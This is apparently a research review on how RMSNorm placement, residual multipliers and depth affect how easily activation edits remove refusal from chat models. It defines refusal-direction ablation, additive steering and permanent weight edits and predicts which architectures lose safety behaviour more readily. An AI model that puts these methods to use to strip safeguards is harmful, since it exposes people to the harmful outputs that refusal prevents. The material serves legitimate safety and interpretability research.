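# Normalization, residual scaling and depth as predictors of how easily activation edits remove safety behaviours

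## The residual stream, normalization layers and edits to activations

Chat models refuse harmful requests because their developers trained them to. Refusal depends on a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, and anyone who has the model's weights can change these directly. Since 2024, researchers have shown on many open-weight models that a simple edit to the activations can weaken refusal or cause a model to refuse a harmless request. The same kind of edit affects some models more than others. Some of that difference presumably comes from how each developer trained its model to refuse. Some may also come from the architecture, through the placement and learned gain of the normalization layers, the scaling of each layer's contribution, or the number of layers.

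### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector with a few thousand coordinates. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. Each layer has two sublayers. Attention moves information between token positions, and the MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small feed-forward network, works on each position separately. At each position, each sublayer computes a new vector, and the model adds it to the old one. The running total is the residual stream, x, and the vector a sublayer adds is its write.

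Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, give a compact notation for this. If c_i is everything that layer i adds, then

x_{i+1} = x_i + c_i

and the stream at any layer equals the token's starting vector plus all the earlier contributions. The sum also divides more finely. An attention sublayer consists of many heads and an MLP of many neurons, and each of them adds its own vector, so *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) describes the stream as the main medium through which all the components interact. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into a score for every possible next token.

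This additive structure makes activation edits easy to carry out, but their effects are hard to predict. A vector added at one layer stays in the sum, and every later sublayer can respond to it. Its share of the total can also shrink as later sublayers add their outputs.

### RMSNorm and where models apply it

Most current models keep the size of these vectors under control with RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number:

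RMSNorm(x) = g ⊙ x / RMS(x), where RMS(x) = √((x₁² + … + x_d²) / d)

Here d is the number of coordinates, ⊙ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate, and g is the norm gain, which starts at 1 in every coordinate and changes during training. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (Zhang and Sennrich, 2019) proposed this method as a form of layer normalization that needs less computation. The older layer normalization also subtracts the mean.

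Multiplying x by a positive constant multiplies RMS(x) by the same constant, so the output of RMSNorm does not change. RMSNorm therefore discards the length of its input. With all gains at 1, it keeps the direction and gives an output of length √d, where d is the number of coordinates. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, the output has length 64 whether the stream had length 20 or 2,000. Learned gains stretch some coordinates more than others, which changes the direction.

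Current models place this operation in three ways. In the equations below, h is the stream between the two sublayers of a layer, x′ is the stream after both, and each Norm has its own gain.

With an input norm only, the model normalizes what each sublayer reads:

h = x + Attn(Norm(x))
x′ = h + MLP(Norm(h))

Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 work this way. Each sublayer receives a vector of controlled size, but nothing limits the size of its write.

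With an input norm and an output norm, the model also normalizes each write before adding it:

h = x + Norm(Attn(Norm(x)))
x′ = h + Norm(MLP(Norm(h)))

Google DeepMind's *Gemma 2* (2024) uses this design to stabilize training. In this design, the gain of the output norm sets the length of each write to the residual stream. If every gain were 1, all the writes in a model would have the same length.

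With an output norm only, the sublayers read the raw stream:

h = x + Norm(Attn(x))
x′ = h + Norm(MLP(h))

This is the design of OLMo 2, a family of fully open models from the Allen Institute for AI. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025), in *2 OLMo 2 Furious*, moved the normalization from the inputs to the outputs after finding in experiments that this made training more stable. Their text prints MLP(x) in the second line, but a table in the same work has MLP(h), which fits the rest of the design. The successor model largely follows OLMo 2 in its modeling, according to *Olmo 3* (2025). In these models the length of the stream does affect the sublayers, although a separate normalization of the attention queries and keys removes part of its influence.

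All three designs differ from the original transformer of 2017, which normalizes the stream itself after each addition:

h = Norm(x + Attn(x))
x′ = Norm(h + MLP(h))

In the 2017 design, the model rescales the whole running total at every step, including any edit it contains. In the three current designs, the total passes through the layers without rescaling. The term "post-norm" can mean either the 2017 design or an output norm. Papers also differ in how they classify some models. *Peri-LN* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares the placements in training and groups OLMo 2 with Gemma 2, as models with norms on both sides of each sublayer. But the equations from OLMo 2's developers, Walsh and colleagues, contain no input norm, and their summary of the architecture lists only output norms. OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 count here as output norm only, because the developers' own description is the better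 authority.

The placement affects how writes should be measured. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), a study of how refusal arises in several model families, compared the summed contributions of the attention heads with the write that actually entered the stream. The ratio should be 1. For the Olmo architecture, it was 3.05 when the calculation ignored the output norm, and 0.9999 when the calculation multiplied each head's contribution by the gain and divided by the root-mean-square size. Llama 3.1 has no output norm, and its ratio was 1.0008 without correction. A method that works on Llama can therefore misstate the size of a write in an Olmo model by a factor of three.

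Some models also scale their writes directly. They multiply each write by a residual multiplier, s, before adding it:

x′ = x + s · write

In most models s is 1. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent exception, Beam, a 52-layer open-weight model from the company Reflection. Beam has both input and output norms, and it scales its writes by 1/√n, where n grows with depth, so a deeper model would add less at each step. Other models use a constant, such as s = 0.22 in one 40-layer model in IBM's Granite family. In a model with an output norm, the multiplier s and the gain g act on the same vector in turn, so only their product matters for the size of the write. Comparing Beam and Gemma 2 by s alone could therefore give a badly wrong result.

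### Four definitions and a worked example

To find a refusal direction, researchers run a model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, average the stream over each set at the same place in the model, and subtract:

r = (μ_harmful − μ_harmless) / ‖μ_harmful − μ_harmless‖

The division makes r a unit vector, so it specifies only a direction. The component of a stream x along r is the number rᵀx.

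Additive steering adds a multiple of the direction while the model runs:

x → x + αr

A positive strength α pushes the stream towards its average state on harmful prompts, and a negative one pushes it away. Directional ablation removes whatever component is already there:

x → x − r(rᵀx)

The third edit is permanent. A weight edit changes each matrix W that writes to the stream, so that its output has no component along r:

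W → W − r(rᵀW)

If neither the starting vectors nor any of the writes have a component along r, the stream never acquires one, and the weight edit has the same effect as ablation at every position and layer. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) proves this equivalence for a transformer whose equations omit normalization. The proof still holds with an input norm, because that norm is applied before the matrix. An output norm is applied after the matrix, before the result is added to the stream, so its gain can restore a component along r that the edited matrix no longer produces.

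The useful measure of how much an edit changes what the model computes is its relative strength, the size of the edit divided by the size of the stream at that place. Adding a vector of length 10 at right angles to a stream of length 20 gives a relative strength of 0.5 and turns the stream by arctan(10/20), about 27 degrees. Adding the same vector at right angles to a stream of length 200 gives a relative strength of 0.05 and turns the stream by arctan(10/200), about 3 degrees. An input norm then discards the difference in length between the two streams. With unit gains, the edit makes up about 45% of the length of the vector that the next sublayer reads in the first case, and about 5% in the second.

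In *Angular Steering*, Vu and Nguyen (2025) use this geometry to describe both additive steering and ablation as rotations of the stream in the plane containing x and r. In their account, additive steering can rotate the stream by any angle less than 180 degrees, while ablation always leaves it at a right angle to r. They also note that a fixed α is hard to interpret because the stream's norm tends to grow from layer to layer, so the same α makes a strong edit early in the model and a weak one later.

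When the two edits are treated as rotations, only the effect of additive steering depends on the stream's length. The angle through which ablation turns the stream depends only on how closely the stream already points along r. If the cosine between them is 0.1, ablation turns the stream by about 6 degrees, whether its length is 20 or 200. An architecture that only lengthens the stream should therefore weaken additive steering at a fixed α without affecting ablation. This account fits models with input norms best. An Olmo sublayer takes the raw stream as input, so a change in length can matter as well as a change in angle.

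### One refusal direction, or several

Arditi and colleagues tested these edits on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Without edits, the models refused nearly all of 100 harmful instructions. When a single direction was ablated, they refused less often and gave unsafe answers. When the direction was added, they began refusing requests from a set of 100 harmless instructions. One model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

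The results showed that one direction could have a large causal effect on refusal across a wide range of model sizes, but a much narrower range of architectures. None of the 13 models has an output norm, because Gemma added one only in its second generation and the experiments used the first. They therefore cannot show whether the placement of norms matters. It also remained unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say that it could represent harm or danger as easily as refusal.

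*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026), a study of refusal across 18 languages, summarizes two later findings that complicate this picture. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found that refusal depends on multidimensional cones, so many different directions within a cone can influence it. Zhao and colleagues (2025) separated a harmfulness direction, which they located at the tokens of the instruction, from a refusal direction at the tokens that follow it. A model may therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply.

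Ifebi and colleagues found signs of this separation. They trained linear classifiers to tell harmful from harmless prompts using only the activations. In most languages the classifiers scored at least 0.85, where 0.5 is chance. These included languages in which the models often complied with harmful requests. They propose that the model refuses only when the component of the stream along r passes a threshold, and that in these languages the component is too small.

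If something like a threshold exists, fragility need not rise smoothly with the strength of an edit. A small difference in the edit's relative strength between two models could produce a large difference in refusal, because one model is closer to its threshold. And if refusal occupies several dimensions, a model may still refuse after an edit removes one direction, because the others remain. That robustness would come from what the model learned, but someone who compared only block equations could easily attribute it to the architecture.

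### Measuring fragility

Fragility is how much of a safety behaviour a model loses under an edit of stated type and strength, with a stated loss of other abilities. A figure for lost refusal means little without the edit's type, its strength and its effect on other abilities, since an edit strong enough to destroy a model's general abilities will also stop it from refusing.

The simplest measure is the share of harmful prompts that a model refuses. Arditi and colleagues counted refusals by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry". This method is quick and repeatable, but it misses refusals in unusual words and doesn't measure the quality of the remaining answers. Many studies now use a second language model as the judge, although judges disagree with one another. Studies also need to measure the unedited model, as a baseline for what an edit could remove. Reflection reports that Beam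 refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones. Both numbers are necessary, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly on the first.

A model can stop refusing without complying harmfully. Suppose an edit cuts a model's refusals from 95 in 100 prompts to 10. If 60 of the 90 remaining answers are repetition, vague generalities or replies to some other question, the model has complied harmfully at most 30 times. Those 30 answers may also be wrong in ways that make them useless, which only someone who knows the subject could tell.

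For this reason Arditi and colleagues gave each answer a second score, from a classifier that labels it safe or unsafe. The two scores together are more informative than either alone, because an edited model that neither refuses nor produces unsafe text has probably stopped making sense. Ifebi and colleagues instead excluded answers that were very short, in the wrong language or full of invalid characters, then counted every remaining answer as a successful attack unless the judge called it a refusal. This filter removes badly broken answers but not fluent ones with no content, so their success rates are closer to a measure of how often the model stopped refusing than of how often it gave useful harmful answers. Arditi and colleagues also found that the effect of the same weight edit depended strongly on the system prompt in Llama 2 models but hardly at all in Qwen models.

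Researchers usually check whether an edit has damaged a model's capabilities by running standard tests of knowledge and reasoning before and after it. In the largest Llama 3 model, Arditi and colleagues recorded a fall from 79.9 to 79.8 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and from 91.2 to 90.8 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most of the other models changed as little. Scores fell consistently, however, on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The larger Yi model lost 3.5 points. TruthfulQA includes questions on conspiracies and stereotypes, which overlap with the topics models tend to refuse, so the fall may reflect the edit's intended effect more than damage to general ability.

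A finer check compares the two models' predictions on harmless prompts. If p(t) is the probability that the original model gives to the next token t, and q(t) is the probability after the edit, their divergence is

D = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

with the sum taken over all possible tokens. It is zero when the predictions match and grows as they part. Divergence can register changes that leave every benchmark score intact, such as a shift in style. It cannot tell a harmless change from a harmful one.

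With these measures, an experimenter can compare how much refusal different models lose, either at equal relative edit strength or at equal divergence on harmless prompts. The two comparisons may rank the models differently. A model that stops refusing under a weak edit may lose its other abilities just as fast, in which case removing its refusal without damaging those abilities is no easier than in other models.

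### Three hypotheses

Released models usually differ in several ways at once. Gemma 2 and Llama 3, for example, differ in normalization, depth, training data and safety training, and any of these could explain a difference in how easily activation edits remove their safety behaviours. It helps to separate the architectural explanations because they lead to different predictions.

The gain hypothesis is that a model is more fragile when its learned norm gains enlarge the refusal direction r relative to the rest of the stream. The gain in an input norm determines how much of an edit along r reaches the next sublayer, while the gain in an output norm determines how large the writes are and how much of each lies along r. A layer's average gain would predict either effect poorly, because the relevant gain is in the coordinates where r is large. If the hypothesis is right, models with a larger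 gain along r should lose more refusal from edits of equal relative strength, and correcting for the gain should remove much of the difference between models.

The scaling hypothesis concerns the residual multiplier s, and more generally the size of the writes compared with the stream and the edit. Small writes leave the stream short, so an edit of fixed length has a greater relative strength, and later writes dilute it less. But a small s can also weaken an edit, because edits change behaviour partly by changing what later sublayers add, and a small s shrinks those changes. If the length of the stream is what matters, differences between models under additive steering should mostly vanish at equal relative strength. Ablation is a separate test, because the angle by which it rotates the stream does not depend on the stream's length.

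The depth hypothesis is that the number of layers itself affects fragility, but it is uncertain whether more layers increase or reduce it. More layers after an edit give the model more opportunities both to offset part of the change, which is called self-repair, and to amplify it. Developers choose depth for other reasons, such as benchmark performance. The Gemma team found that a deeper 9-billion-parameter model scored slightly better than a wider one of the same size, averaging 52.0 against 50.8 on four benchmarks. A clean test would vary only depth, and released model families only come close to that. The 13- and 32-billion-parameter versions of OLMo 2 have 40 and 64 layers, with the same width (5,120 coordinates) and the same placement of norms. But they use different forms of attention, and the larger one trained on about a trillion more tokens.

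## What signal-propagation theory predicts

Signal-propagation theory studies how the size of activations, and of small disturbances to them, changes from layer to layer. Researchers developed it to explain why deep networks are hard to train. The derivatives that scale the error signal as it moves backwards through the layers during training also scale a disturbance moving forwards. An activation edit is such a disturbance, so the theory also makes predictions about edits. Most of its results describe networks at initialization, when the weights are random. Refusal exists only in trained models, so each prediction applies to refusal only if it still holds after training.

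### The Jacobian of RMSNorm

The Jacobian of an operation is the matrix J of its derivatives. If a small vector δ disturbs the input, the output changes by about Jδ. With all gains at 1, RMSNorm(x) equals √d · x/‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the length of the stream. Let x̂ = x/‖x‖ be the unit vector along the stream. Adding δ changes the stream's length by about x̂ᵀδ, the part of δ that lies along the stream, so

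RMSNorm(x + δ) ≈ √d (x + δ) / (‖x‖ + x̂ᵀδ) ≈ RMSNorm(x) + (√d/‖x‖)(δ − x̂(x̂ᵀδ))

The Jacobian is therefore

J = (√d/‖x‖)(I − x̂x̂ᵀ)

where I is the identity matrix. Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, and Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse*, both use this formula to study how deep transformers lose information.

The first factor, √d/‖x‖, makes a fixed disturbance smaller when the stream is longer, as in the earlier example with streams of length 20 and 200. The second factor removes the part of the disturbance that lies along the stream, because that part changes only the stream's length. If the cosine between the stream and the refusal direction r is c, a disturbance along r keeps a fraction √(1 − c²) of its length. That is 99.5% at c = 0.1 and 80% at c = 0.6, so the second factor matters only when the stream points strongly along r. Everett tested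 this factor's importance in random networks by replacing RMSNorm with a version that rescales but removes no direction. The effective rank of the network's Jacobian, roughly the number of directions in which disturbances get through, changed by at most 0.4% of its maximum.

As in Vu and Nguyen's rotation account, only additive steering depends on the stream's length. Its effect falls as 1/‖x‖, whereas the disturbance from ablation has length c‖x‖, so ‖x‖ cancels:

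‖Jδ‖ = √d · c√(1 − c²)

The Jacobian is accurate only for small edits. For the edit of relative strength 0.5 in the earlier example, it gives a share of 50%, but the exact share is 45%. A learned gain g multiplies each coordinate of the result, so it can favour or suppress r regardless of the stream's length.

### How fast the stream grows

Since the length of the stream matters so much for additive steering, the next thing to predict is that length. Suppose the stream starts at length 1 and every sublayer adds a write of length s in a random direction u. One addition gives

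‖x + su‖² = ‖x‖² + 2s xᵀu + s²

The middle term is zero on average, because a random direction is as likely to point against the stream as with it. It is also small in any single case, since two random vectors with 4,096 coordinates typically have a cosine of about 1/64. After L writes, the expected squared length is

‖x‖² = 1 + s²L

*Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) has the same derivation for unit writes.

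A 32-layer model has 64 writes, so its stream ends at length √65 (about 8.1) if s = 1 and √2 (about 1.4) if s = 1/8. Halfway through, after 32 writes, the stream lengths are 5.7 and 1.2, so an edit of length 0.5 added there has a relative strength of 0.09 with s = 1 and 0.41 with s = 1/8. Someone comparing the two models at a fixed α would conclude that the one with s = 1/8 is far more fragile.

The multiplier also affects how large each layer's write is relative to the stream it joins. With s = 1, the ratio of their lengths falls from 1 at the first layer to 0.125 at the 64th. With s = 1/8, it falls from 0.125 to 0.089. The two models' ratios therefore differ greatly in the early layers but only a little in the late ones.

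Everett checked the growth law in random networks made only of feedforward blocks. After 384 blocks, the stream's root-mean-square size had risen from 1 to 14.5 with an input norm and to 19.7 with an output norm. The two placements therefore behave almost alike at initialization. Growth is slightly faster with the output norm because it fixes every write at full size, while the blocks behind an input norm shrink their inputs a little.

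Kim and colleagues trained models with up to 3.2 billion parameters on 30 billion tokens and tracked the variance of the residual stream, which is close to its squared length divided by its dimension d. In models with only an input norm, the variance grew roughly linearly with depth at first, but the growth became exponential as training went on. In models that also had an output norm, it stayed much closer to linear because each normalized output adds about the same amount of variance.

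*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) also attributes exponential growth in variance to the input norm. That description is loose because, according to Everett, the paper's theory places the growth between linear and exponential, assuming independent random quantities. Everett measured two GPT-2 models, an older OpenAI family with input norms, and found that training speeds up the growth mostly in the final blocks. *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs* (2026) compared input-norm models with 12 to 32 layers, keeping the rest of the architecture and training fixed, and found that the deeper models ended with higher variance.

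Trained models break both assumptions behind the linear law. One is that writes have a fixed length. *Learning in Compact Spaces* points out that a sublayer can overwrite a stream of length √L only with a write of about the same length, which creates pressure during training to enlarge later writes. It suggests that most of this growth comes from the gain of the input norm, because regularization keeps the weights small. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (Adila, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP writes in a Llama model were 40 to 70% as long as the whole output of their layer. If writes had unit length, the last write in a 64-write stream would be only about 12% as long as the stream. If every write were 40% as long as the stream it joined, and at right angles to it, 64 writes would make the stream about 115 times as long.

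The other assumption is that writes point in unrelated directions. If all 64 pointed the same way, the stream would reach length 65 at s = 1 and 9 at s = 1/8. Real models fall between these two cases. *Transformers Get Stable* (2024), an earlier theory of signal propagation in language models, reports a correlation between what a block reads and what it adds, but in practice this correlation did not make the variance grow too large. The formula 1 + s²L is best read as describing an untrained model. For models with input norm only, it probably understates the length of a trained stream.

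### Rescaling a model without changing its answers

One prediction follows from the block equations without any assumption about random weights. This derivation is new, and none of the works cited here makes the argument in this form, although Everett mentions that earlier researchers observed a related symmetry in the residual stream of input-norm models.

In some models, every sublayer and the final step that scores the next token read the stream through an input norm. Suppose we multiply each starting vector, as it enters the stream, and every write by the same positive constant k. In a Llama model, we can scale the writes by multiplying the matrices that write to the stream by k. In Gemma 2, which normalizes its writes, we multiply the gains of the output norms instead.

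The first sublayer now reads Norm(kx), which equals Norm(x). It computes the same write c as before, the model multiplies it by k, and the new stream is

kx + kc = k(x + c)

The second sublayer faces the same situation, and so does every later one. The stream is k times as long throughout, every sublayer receives exactly the input it received before, and the last norm removes k before the model scores the next token. The two models give the same probabilities for every prompt. (Real norms add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid division by zero, so the match is exact only if that constant is negligible.)

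Now apply the edits. For additive steering,

Norm(kx + αr) = Norm(x + (α/k)r)

With k = 10, an edit of strength 20 does what an edit of strength 2 did in the original. An experimenter who used the same α on both would find the longer-streamed model more robust, although the two are the same model in every respect that a user could observe. For directional ablation,

kx − r(rᵀkx) = k(x − r(rᵀx))

which is k times the old result, so refusal falls by exactly the same amount in both models. The weight edit also has the same effect, because removing r from a matrix and multiplying the matrix by k can happen in either order.

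A fixed α therefore cannot measure fragility across models of this kind, because the result depends on an arbitrary choice of units. Relative strength avoids this problem, and so does adding the raw difference between the harmful and harmless means, because that difference scales by k along with the stream. Converting it to a unit vector and then choosing α by hand brings the problem back.

The argument applies only when the starting vectors and the writes are scaled by the same factor. Reducing s while leaving the starting vectors alone changes the balance between them and the writes, which usually changes the model's answers. But training can compensate for a change in s. A model with s = 1/8 and write matrices eight times as large computes exactly what the original model computes with s = 1. Everett proves a related result for networks whose activation functions scale with their inputs.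 Models with different combinations of multiplier and weight size compute the same function as each other at the start and throughout training, if the learning rate and other optimizer settings are adjusted to match. In practice developers rarely make these adjustments, so the multiplier can affect what the model learns, but little can be inferred about the trained model's residual stream from the multiplier's stated value alone.

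The argument's first step fails for the OLMo 2 design, which has only an output norm, because its sublayers read kx without a norm to remove the k first. The output norm still cancels the k if the longer input makes the sublayer's output longer without changing its direction. Everett uses this to treat the two placements as equivalent for blocks with ReLU, an activation function that passes positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero.

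OLMo 2's attention sublayers nearly meet the condition, because normalized queries and keys keep the attention pattern fixed while the rest of the calculation scales with the input. Its MLPs don't meet it because their SiLU function, z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), is curved near zero, so scaling the inputs changes the ratio between neurons' outputs. For example, two neurons with inputs of 1 and −1 give 0.73 and −0.27, but with inputs of 10 and −10 they give about 10 and −0.0005. The second neuron then contributes almost nothing, so the MLP's output points in a different direction, and the output norm can correct only its length.

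In such a model, rescaling the stream changes the outputs as well as the effects of edits, so the justification for using relative strength is no longer exact. Even an edit along the stream, which an input norm would hide completely from the MLPs, can change their outputs. How much this matters at realistic stream magnitudes is an empirical question. If the MLP inputs are mostly far from zero, SiLU behaves much like ReLU and the rescaling argument holds approximately.

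### What later layers do to an edit

An edit reaches the end of the model by two routes. It stays in the running sum, which carries it forward unchanged, and it also alters what later sublayers write. If J_ℓ is the Jacobian of sublayer ℓ, including its norm, the effect on the final stream is

(I + sJ_L) … (I + sJ_2)(I + sJ_1) δ

Multiplying out the brackets gives one term for the edit itself, then terms for its passage through one sublayer, two sublayers and so on.

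Everett's formulas for random feedforward blocks with input norm and ReLU describe how both the stream and an edit grow. One block multiplies the stream's expected squared length by 1 + κs²d/‖x‖², where κ is the average squared output of the activation function. It multiplies the squared length of a small edit by 1 + ps²d/‖x‖², where p is the average squared slope. For ReLU both averages are one half, because the function lets through half of its inputs, so the stream and the edit grow at the same rate. An edit that starts at a relative strength of 0.1 is still at about 0.1 after the last block, regardless of depth or s.

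The direction of the edit is less well preserved. In the same calculation, the cosine between the final disturbance and the original edit is 1/√(1 + s²L/2). With 64 blocks it is 0.17 at s = 1 and 0.82 at s = 1/8, so a small multiplier largely preserves the edit, while a large one lets later layers change most of it. In a random network this change is noise, but in a trained one it may be exactly what produces or prevents a refusal, so the theory does not predict whether a small s helps or hinders steering. A small s should make additive steering more effective if refusal depends more or less directly on the component along r, but could make it less effective if refusal depends on a chain of later sublayers responding to r.

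Training also makes the responses of different layers more similar. Everett computed the Jacobians of the feedforward blocks in the two GPT-2 models, on one prompt, before and after training. With random weights, the Jacobians of different blocks were unrelated. After training, their average cosines were 0.18 in the smaller model and 0.15 in the larger. The combined response was 1.78 times as large as unrelated blocks would give in the smaller model and 2.23 times as large in the larger, about half of what perfect agreement would produce. Later layers therefore amplify a disturbance more than the random calculation predicts, although the faster growth of a trained residual stream works against this.

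Many edits act at every layer at once, and for these the number of layers matters more. Tarawneh (2026), in *Depth Laws for the Precision Floor of Trained Neural Networks*, analysed a related case, the rounding errors that arise when a network stores its numbers with few bits. Each layer adds an independent error proportional to the size of its own activations. An error in a write enters the stream multiplied by s and contributes s² to the total squared error, so with D layers

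A² = A₀² + Cs²D

where A is the network's overall sensitivity, A₀ comes from its first and last steps, and C depends on the architecture. At fixed s, sensitivity approaches growth with √D. If s = 1/√D, depth makes no difference.

Tarawneh tested this on trained networks by finding the noise level at which accuracy fell halfway to chance. The measured dependence on depth agreed with the prediction in 12 of 13 architectures, mostly image classifiers, and in GPT-2 models with 12 to 48 layers. Residual networks scaled by 1/√D did not lose noise tolerance with depth. A control that kept the residual connections but fixed s did lose it, which is good evidence that the scaling is the cause. Input norms also prevented the loss, as the growth law predicts. With unit writes, the ℓth write's share of the stream is 1/√ℓ, so the squared errors add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on. Going from 64 to 128 writes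 raises that sum from 4.7 to 5.4, whereas equal shares would double it.

The theory does not always hold, even for noise. It failed Tarawneh's own validity check in two small Pythia language models, whose measured sensitivity depended on how much noise he used. Training networks with noise also changed the relationship, roughly doubling tolerance in shallow networks but helping less as depth increased.

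Unlike rounding noise, ablation and weight edits remove the same direction from every write, so their effects can add up instead of averaging out. Suppose that on harmful prompts each unit write has a component of 0.1 along r, always with the same sign, and is otherwise random. After 64 writes at s = 1, the component along r is 6.4, and the rest of the stream has a norm of about 8. The stream's cosine with r is 0.62, so ablation would turn the final stream by 39 degrees. If the signs were random, ablation would typically turn it by about 6 degrees. With consistent signs, the angle is 49 degrees after 128 writes at s = 1 and 30 degrees after 64 writes at s = 1/8.

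Everett found the same contrast in random networks. When each block had one weight matrix and a ReLU, the average writes of different blocks shared a direction, and their sum grew in proportion to depth. Adding a second matrix made the directions unrelated, and the sum then grew roughly as the square root of depth. Transformer MLPs have this second matrix, so their average writes start out in unrelated directions, and any consistent push towards refusal has to come from training. A larger angle means only that ablation takes the model further from its normal state. It does not guarantee a larger loss of refusal, because ablation sets the component along r to zero in all these cases.

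### Scaling rules for deep models

The growth of the stream is a practical problem for developers, and their remedies are the reason that released models differ in s and in the placement of norms. An early remedy kept the 2017 design, which normalizes the stream after each addition. *DeepNet*, from 2022, modified the residual connection to

x′ = Norm(ax + write)

with a constant a greater than 1, and paired it with smaller initial weights. The method, DeepNorm, allowed its developers to train transformers with up to 1,000 layers. Since the norm discards any common factor, enlarging the old stream by a is the same as multiplying the write by s = 1/a. Liu, Zeng and colleagues, in *BranchNorm* (2024), objected that holding updates down in this way helps early in training but can leave the finished model undertrained.

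In the 2017 design and in DeepNorm, the residual stream returns to the same length after every addition, apart from the effect of learned gains. A fixed α therefore has the same relative strength at every layer. Later writes never become small compared with the stream, so they turn an edit away from its original direction much faster than they do with input norms. Wang and colleagues make the same comparison for attention at initialization. Its contribution stays constant from layer to layer in the 2017 design but falls roughly as one over the layer number with input norms.

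Sun and colleagues call this decline the curse of depth. They found that nearly half of the layers in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families were less effective than expected. When the residual stream's norm is large compared with that of a layer's output, the layer does little more than pass its input on. Late layers therefore do little to amplify or repair an activation edit, and a count of layers overstates how much processing the edit undergoes.

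As a remedy, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of the norm in layer ℓ by 1/√ℓ. This scales a sublayer's input, so it resembles a smaller input gain more than a smaller s. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) derives how the stream's variance builds up with and without LayerNorm Scaling, starting from the fact that the variance of RMSNorm's output depends only on the gain. If sublayers respond in proportion to their inputs, and ℓ counts writes, 64 scaled writes bring the stream to length 2.4 instead of 8.1. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) tested LayerNorm Scaling and found that it did not increase the use of later layers and concentrated computation earlier in the model.

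Output norms are another way to control the writes. Kim and colleagues found that the gains of these norms start near 1 and come to differ across depth during training. When they froze the gains at 1, the deeper layers contributed less relative to the stream. A model with output norms can therefore enlarge its later writes if that lowers the training loss, so the norm limits growth but does not determine it. *Pangu Ultra* (2025), a large dense language model, uses the gains to control scale directly. Its output-norm gains start at values inversely proportional to the model's depth, so g serves the purpose that s serves in other models.

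The main theoretical dispute about s is how fast it should shrink as depth grows. Dey, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't be lazy*, compared rules of the form s = L^(−q), where L is the number of layers and q is a fixed exponent (α in the paper). By the growth law, the squared length at initialization after L writes is 1 + L^(1−2q), so q must be at least 0.5 for it to stay bounded as L grows. With 64 writes, the squared length is 65 at q = 0, 2 at q = 0.5 and about 1.02 at q = 1.

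To choose between q = 0.5 and q = 1, Dey and colleagues looked at what a block can learn. They expanded the effect of one training step on a toy block with two weights multiplied together. The part that is linear in the weight changes has size 1/L under either rule. The non-linear part has size L^(q−2), so the ratio of the non-linear part to the linear part is L^(q−1). At q = 0.5 this ratio is one eighth with 64 layers and keeps falling as depth increases, while at q = 1 it doesn't change with depth. They call blocks "lazy" if the ratio falls with depth, and call the rule with q = 1 CompleteP.

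In the CompleteP experiments, which used models with input norms, CompleteP was the only rule for which the best learning rate stayed the same from 2 to 128 layers. With 1.5 billion parameters outside the embeddings, it needed 11.8% less computation than a baseline with no depth scaling when each had its best shape, and 34.4% less at 179 layers. The rule q = 0.5 did worse than the baseline at both shapes. Beam's 1/√n scaling is a q = 0.5 rule, but Beam also has output norms, so the result may not apply to it.

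CompleteP matters for edits because it sets the multiplier and the training rule together, so that each block contributes about 1/L of the total change in the stream. Sixty-four changes of size 1/64 add up to 1 if they point in the same direction, but only to about 1/8 if their directions are random. The trained stream therefore depends on how closely the changes align, which cannot be determined from s at initialization. A "lazy" block can still respond nonlinearly to an activation edit, because the term refers to changes in weights.

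Researchers do not even agree on which design copes best with depth. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares several designs in networks with up to 512 layers, as baselines for a new method. The 2017 design failed at 192 layers and above. Models with both norms got worse beyond 96 layers, as did models with LayerNorm Scaling. Models with input norm alone kept improving up to 256 layers but were worse at 512. DeepNorm was the only baseline that improved at every depth. These results cast doubt on the idea that slower growth of the stream is always better, and they make it risky to infer anything about robustness from training stability.

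*Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) reports that a language model's loss falls in inverse proportion to its depth, and proposes that this happens because many layers do similar jobs and average out one another's errors. If refusal works this way, editing what one layer writes to the residual stream should have little effect, because the other layers still contribute. Removing the same direction from every layer's writes would defeat the averaging. Depth would then protect against local edits but not against the global edits that most studies of refusal use.

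### The predicted signs

In the table below, a plus means the change makes an edit disturb the model's computation more, which should make the model more fragile if refusal responds in proportion. A minus means less disturbance, and a zero means no effect. The ablation column assumes ablation at every layer and includes weight edits.

| Change to the model | Additive steering, fixed α | Additive steering, equal relative strength | Directional ablation | When the prediction holds |
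|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting vectors and all writes multiplied by the same k > 1 | − | 0 | 0 | Always, if everything reads through an input norm |
| Larger input gain along r than elsewhere | + | + | + | Always, for what the next sublayer reads |
| Larger s, or larger output gains overall | − | 0 | + | At initialization only |
| More layers, fixed s, edit at the same fraction of depth | − | 0 | + | At initialization only |
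| More layers, s = 1/√L | 0 | 0 | 0, or + if writes agree along r | At initialization, except the plus, which needs training |
| Output norm added to an input norm | + in later layers | None | None | After training; almost no difference at initialization |
| Output norm in place of an input norm | None | None | None | Matches input norm only if sublayer outputs scale with their inputs |

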